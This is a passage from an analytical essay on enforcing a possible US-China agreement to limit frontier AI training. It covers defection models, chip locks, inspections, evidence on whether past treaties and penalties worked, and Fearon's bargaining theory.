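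Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can check that they do it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the limit moves to 25.5 months. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If computing power did not grow, the time available to respond would not shrink, which is another reason to consider capping the number of chips. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the dates matter less than the direction and rough size of each change.

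### What the simple model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie's model has only two players. With three, a state has to worry about two possible defectors, and may depend on one rival to punish the other. Forethought gives the example of Europe catching up with the leaders under Plan A. China could reach some European data centres that the United States could not, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them if Europe broke the deal. China and Europe could also break the deal together.

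Scoring defeat the same as catastrophe makes defecting look worse than it would to a real government, which would presumably rather lose to a rival than see a nuclear war. If defeat had a value of 0.3 instead of 0, with U(W) still at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. This drop is modest, but it would be larger for a government that thinks it could live comfortably under a rival's dominance.

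Breaches are also all-or-nothing in the model, and the first one ends the agreement. Real states might commit smaller breaches, such as refusing one inspection or privately researching how to break locks without using the results. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover from a small breach if the offender had not gained much of a lead. The offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. The other side would still wonder whether there were more secret data centres, so inspectors would have to search more widely than before.

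The model, like that of Abraham and colleagues, also assumes that both governments see the same odds and dangers. In practice, one may think AI is very dangerous while the other thinks it is mostly a business opportunity. The less worried government is then more likely to defect, whatever its rival believes.

### When one side is ahead

A state that leads the race has less reason to join than a state with an equal rival. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the laggard. The leader will refuse an equal agreement unless it puts P(doom) above about 17%. The laggard has a lot to gain from an agreement, so it could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

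A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has reason to delay an agreement, and American companies have their own reasons to want a lead. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over China by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. It said such a lead by 2028 would be enormously advantageous, though it also thought a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

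The leader must also consider its position if the agreement fails. Forethought points out that Plan A would let China catch up in both chips and algorithms, so the United States would face a stronger rival after a collapse. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors puts the chance of a breakdown or serious decline at about 50% in the first ten years, or roughly 7% a year. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a plan meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change it depends on.

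Suppose the leader puts P(doom) at 0.3 and has an 80% chance of winning, so that racing now is worth 0.84. If the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the leader's chance of winning has dropped to 55% by then, joining is worth 0.79 and the leader should refuse. If the leader regained its 80% chance after a collapse, joining would be worth 0.92. The chip reserves in Plan A could restore that chance, although the lead in algorithms would be gone, and so make the leader more willing to sign. But they would also make China less willing to enforce the agreement by destroying the data centres, because China would then return to its old disadvantage.

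### When a government changes

U(W) and P(doom) reflect what a particular government wants and fears, so they may change when a new government takes office. Suppose an agreement keeps P(W|D) at 0.6. A president with a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 0.1 values defecting at 0.81 and stays. If the next president has a U(W) of 2 and a P(doom) of 0.05, defecting is worth 1.14, even though the monitoring and the balance of power haven't changed. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* dates the decline of nuclear arms control between the two countries from President George W. Bush's decision in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had been in force for 30 years.

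Locks on chips hinder open withdrawal by a new leader more than they hinder secret cheating. A new president could leave a verification-only agreement in a day and use every chip without restriction. Under a ruleset agreement, the president would first have to build new chips or break the locks on existing ones, and the delay could last until the next election.

A government that felt trapped might also secretly look for a way out. A president who thought the agreement was a mistake could comply in public while paying engineers to search for flaws in the locks, and the next government would inherit whatever they had found.

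## What past treaties show, and whether states will sign

A model of defection depends on numbers that nobody can observe, such as how much a president values winning an AI race. Past treaties, only some of which include penalties, offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers have measured what a few of them achieved. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collects these measurements.

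### Treaties with and without penalties

Hoffman and colleagues went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically. Those 82 gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so this sample is tiny. It is probably also unrepresentative, since researchers tend to study treaties with good data.

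Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including a rise in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

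The researchers also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Oversight and transparency are the closest of the four to verification, so the finding fits the argument that inspections do little good unless somebody acts on what they find. Poirier and Hoffman go further, advising that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

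That advice seems stronger than the evidence. Poirier acknowledged in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. Something other than penalties must therefore explain why they were the most successful group. One likely explanation is the daily income from trade, which the reference agreement would not provide.

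Poirier defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. The study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed a wider definition that included "naming and shaming". No past treaty has relied on anything like a chip lock, so the findings apply to legal clauses and not to physical enforcement.

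They are also a poor measure of how much difference a clause makes. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and child labour, the researchers converted each estimated effect to a Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A Z-statistic therefore grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. If a treaty cut pollution by 5%, a study with a standard error of 5 percentage points would give a Z of 1, and a study with four times as much data would give a Z of about 2.

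The timing of the effects makes it harder to credit them to penalties. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty came into force, according to Hoffman's own summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. A penalty normally has no legal force until the treaty does. Governments may change course early because they expect the penalty, or they may sign after they have already decided to change course.

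The Paris climate agreement has no formal enforcement and relies on publicity to embarrass governments that miss their targets. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a later study which found that this can be an effective incentive for many countries. Public embarrassment would probably work less well for secret training runs, because a government can publish another country's emissions but may be unwilling to publish an intelligence report about a hidden data centre.

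### What arms control negotiators have accepted

The review found better results among treaties negotiated by only a few countries, perhaps fewer than five. This finding may not apply to an agreement between the United States and China, because the review covered only treaties with more than two parties. It left out the bilateral nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are the closest precedents for the reference agreement.

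The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains a database that does include bilateral treaties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) used it to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two countries inspected each other 95% of the time. In multilateral treaties, an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

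All ten clauses in which states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar surveillance were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. An American-Chinese AI agreement could include both. A ban on concealment would be especially useful because it would make hiding a data centre a breach in itself, regardless of how the chips inside were used.

Judging by past treaties, a joint office that monitored both countries' data centres continuously would be unusual for two rivals, but rivals have accepted close observation before. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned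 missile.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have historically not demanded challenge inspections when the suspect had a great power as its patron. They propose an automatic trigger, such as an anomaly in computing data, that would send inspectors without any government having to make an accusation. The case for such a trigger is even stronger in the reference agreement, where the suspect would itself be a great power, though the system would have to handle many false alarms.

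Qualified inspectors may be harder to find than suitable triggers for enforcement. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A shortage of people who can judge what a training run was doing would favour penalties triggered by a broken seal or a missing chip, which a less specialised inspector can recognise.

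The database describes the terms of treaties, not whether the treaties worked or lasted, and it covers inspection more than punishment. It is useful mainly as a guide to what governments have been willing to sign.

### Who accepts a penalty

A link between penalties and good results would not prove that the penalties caused them, because governments choose which treaties to join, and those that mean to comply have little to fear from a penalty. Suppose 100 countries consider a treaty and 50 of them already intend to do what it requires. If the treaty has no penalty, all 100 sign for the good publicity and 50 comply. If it has a severe penalty, only the willing 50 sign, and all of them comply. Compliance among signatories is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, although the same 50 countries comply in both.

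The bias can also make penalties look less effective than they are, because negotiators have most reason to insist on them where the temptation to cheat is strongest. For example, an easy treaty with no penalty might have 90% compliance, and a hard treaty with a penalty 60%. The penalty would look harmful, even if compliance with the hard treaty would have been only 40% without it.

Researchers have disagreed about how much selection matters for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it changed what countries did. Jana von Stein objected that much of the apparent effect came from which countries chose to accept it. In reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, matched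 countries that had accepted the article with comparable ones that had not. They still found a substantial effect, close to the original estimate, and argued that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them.

Screening is useful in an AI agreement because a government's willingness to accept a penalty is evidence about its plans. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to intend to comply or to cheat, and that a sincere government would accept a harsh clause 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. If Beijing signs, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50% to 80% before any inspection.

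One sincere government in five refuses to sign, perhaps because it fears false alarms. A treaty with 190 members can work without a few of them, but an agreement between two countries needs both.

### Helping or punishing

Some scholars hold what political scientists call the managerial view, that penalties address the wrong problem. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that governments generally mean to keep their treaties, and that most breaches come from unclear rules or from a state's inability to carry them out. They recommended clarifying the rules, helping the state and continuing to talk, and called the effort to put deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time" (quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, 2006).

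Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted that states generally comply with treaties and have done so with little enforcement. But they thought it was badly mistaken to conclude that enforcement matters little, because governments often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They found that self-interest and enforcement both play a significant part when a treaty requires more.

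A treaty's depth is how much it changes its members' behaviour. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at ten times the size of any run either country had planned. Both countries would comply without any threat of penalties, but the agreement would change nothing. A cap at half the planned size would change a lot, but it would also give each government much more to gain by breaking it. That gain is G in the deterrence condition, so the agreement would need a larger penalty or a better chance of detection.

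One of their examples is American-Soviet arms control, where the treaties did not greatly alter either side's weapons programmes. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, doubts that this shows an enforcement problem. If weak enforcement had been keeping leaders out of agreements they badly wanted, they should have been unhappy and looking for better ways to monitor each other. American officials in the 1950s mostly were not, and many preferred to keep building weapons.

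The managerial view would still explain some breaches of an AI agreement. A government might not know that a company had split a training run across several sites, or the agreement might not say whether a split run counts as a single run. Punishing a state in either case would do little good. But helping a government comply can take months, and the chips keep running in the meantime. A sensible clause might therefore require the disputed work to stop at once and leave blame to be settled later. Greece's suspension from emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol, for poor records, would be consistent with both schools.

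### Harder bargaining over a lasting deal

In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over an agreement and then enforce it. In the bargaining stage, each state prefers a different one of two versions of a deal, and both lose something every year until one gives in. In the enforcement stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the version they chose, and if either cheats, both stop cooperating for good.

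Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but Fearon shows that it also makes states bargain harder over the terms. A better version of a lasting deal pays off every year, so it is worth holding out for, and waiting costs a patient government less. If the dispute doesn't end at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the yearly difference between getting the better version and the worse one, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%. The formula then gives one year. Changing only r gives the other rows:

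| Discount rate | Average wait | Chance of a deal within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

These are the longest average waits the model allows, and the states may settle sooner. The wait depends as much on each state's losses without a deal as on its patience. If each state lost only 1 a year without a deal, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would be five years instead of one. Governments that do not much fear an AI race can therefore argue about the terms for a long time.

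Better enforcement can cause a dispute over how to divide an agreement's gains that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 1 a year in total. One version gives the United States 0.8 and China 0.2, and the other reverses the shares. Undetected cheating brings the cheater 2 a year. Without a deal, the United States breaks even and China loses 2 a year, because it is behind. Both discount the future at 10%.

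The United States would cheat on the Chinese version unless China could discover the breach and respond within about a year. It would comply with its own version even if discovery and response took five years. If detection takes two years, only the American version can work, so the two sides have nothing to bargain over. If locks and inspections cut the time to six months, both versions can work. China then has a reason to hold out for its own version, and if the two sides do not settle at once, reaching agreement takes two and a half years on average.

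Fearon's result depends on states having only two versions of an agreement to choose from. When they can propose any compromise, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction, and in some models they agree immediately. His historical evidence is suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority expired. In the next big dispute over farm subsidies, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

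The arms race is his main case. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return, so he was waiting for a better deal. Monitoring was also an obstacle. When Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev answered that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese.

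A shorter agreement would be easier to reach. In Fearon's model, states settle faster when the benefits will last only a short time, because they gain less by holding out for better terms. Two governments might therefore accept strong penalties more readily in a two-year trial than in a 20-year agreement. A known end date gives both sides a reason to cheat, so a trial that renews automatically unless either side objects would be safer than one that expires.

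A government that expects transformative AI within a few years also has less time to benefit from a better deal, so it has less reason to hold out for one. The same belief gives it more reason to cheat after signing.

### Whether penalties put officials off

In *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) tested whether stronger penalties make governments less likely to sign agreements. Their 95 participants had an average of 22 years' experience and included former members of Congress, senior trade and Treasury officials, business executives and staff of non-governmental organisations.

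Each participant read about a proposed trade agreement. A randomly chosen group read that an independent body would promptly punish any country in breach by taking away some of the treaty's benefits, while the rest read that the treaty had no formal way to punish anyone. Participants then used a five-step scale, with each step covering 20 percentage points, to rate how likely they would be to sign. The researchers then told them there was a 50% chance that the United States would be unable to comply, and asked again.

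Before the warning, 64% of participants put their chance of signing above 60%, and afterwards 37% did. The average answer fell by 0.74 of a step, or about 15 percentage points. The drop was only 3 points larger among people whose treaty had a penalty, a difference that could easily be chance. It should have been much larger if fear of punishment were the reason. Participants disliked making a promise their country might break, even without a formal penalty.

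Patience mattered more. The researchers measured it by offering participants a series of choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60. After the warning, those who preferred to wait were about 11 points more cautious about signing, which suggests that they were thinking about reputation or later retaliation. In related work, the same team had found that an enforcement mechanism made people more likely to sign, presumably because it would also bind the other countries.

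With only 95 participants, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect of penalties. In the fullest version of the analysis, the extra drop from enforcement was 0.25 of a step, with a standard error of 0.21, so plausible values run from a further fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 3. A fall of 13 points would be nearly as large as the average effect of the warning.

The penalty was also mild for built-in enforcement. Hafner-Burton and colleagues had drafted two harsher versions, one with automatic punishment and one with extra penalties such as payments, but dropped both after officials who tested the survey judged them implausible in any foreseeable trade law. The officials' reaction may be more informative for an AI agreement than the main result, because experienced people found an automatic penalty hard to imagine even in trade, the field with the best-developed enforcement.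 Everyone in the study was American, and nobody has run it with Chinese officials.

### Washington and Beijing

Fearon's argument predicts that when governments think nobody could enforce a deal, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague commitments for political reasons, or not bargain at all.

All three describe the United States and China fairly well. American and Chinese researchers are working together on monitoring. Shih and colleagues argue that verification could allow more cooperation on cross-border risks, and they want the two countries to develop the tools in a way both can trust. The two governments have agreed on an incident channel and a dialogue. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since neither military was known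 to be planning otherwise. There is no public sign of talks on limiting training runs.

In September, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" and refused to slow AI development, which suggests a different obstacle. A president who thinks his country is winning might say such things even if perfect inspections were available, just as Dulles saw no hurry to end an arms race that favoured the United States. If that is the reason, better locks and inspections will not persuade Washington to negotiate. A greater fear of accidents might, because each year without a deal would then seem more dangerous.

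Trump's objection at the UN was to a global authority, so it leaves room for penalties that each side applies to the other. Under the trade truce of October 2025, either side could restore its own export limits if the other broke the agreement, without either government having to accept an outside judge. A similar arrangement for AI would be easier to sign than a joint council, but also easier to trade away for something unrelated.

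Beijing is friendlier to international institutions, but not obviously to penalties. Its World AI Cooperation Organization focuses mainly on spreading AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, a plain reference to American chip controls. A treaty that punished breaches by cutting off chips would require China to accept a version of the measure it opposes, and would hurt the United States much less, since American companies design most of the chips. China would presumably want a penalty that hurt both sides about equally, such as the loss of equal deposits of computing power abroad.

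The American Constitution also makes treaties hard to ratify. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one, and in 1963 senators insisted on inspections that Moscow would not accept. A president can avoid the Senate by signing a political agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president can easily leave it, as Trump did. A president can also leave a ratified treaty, as George W. Bush did when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. Congress could make leaving harder by writing the agreement's rules into ordinary law, which a president cannot repeal alone. China has no independent legislature that could hold its leaders to a promise by law, so American negotiators would have more reason to ask for a physical guarantee.
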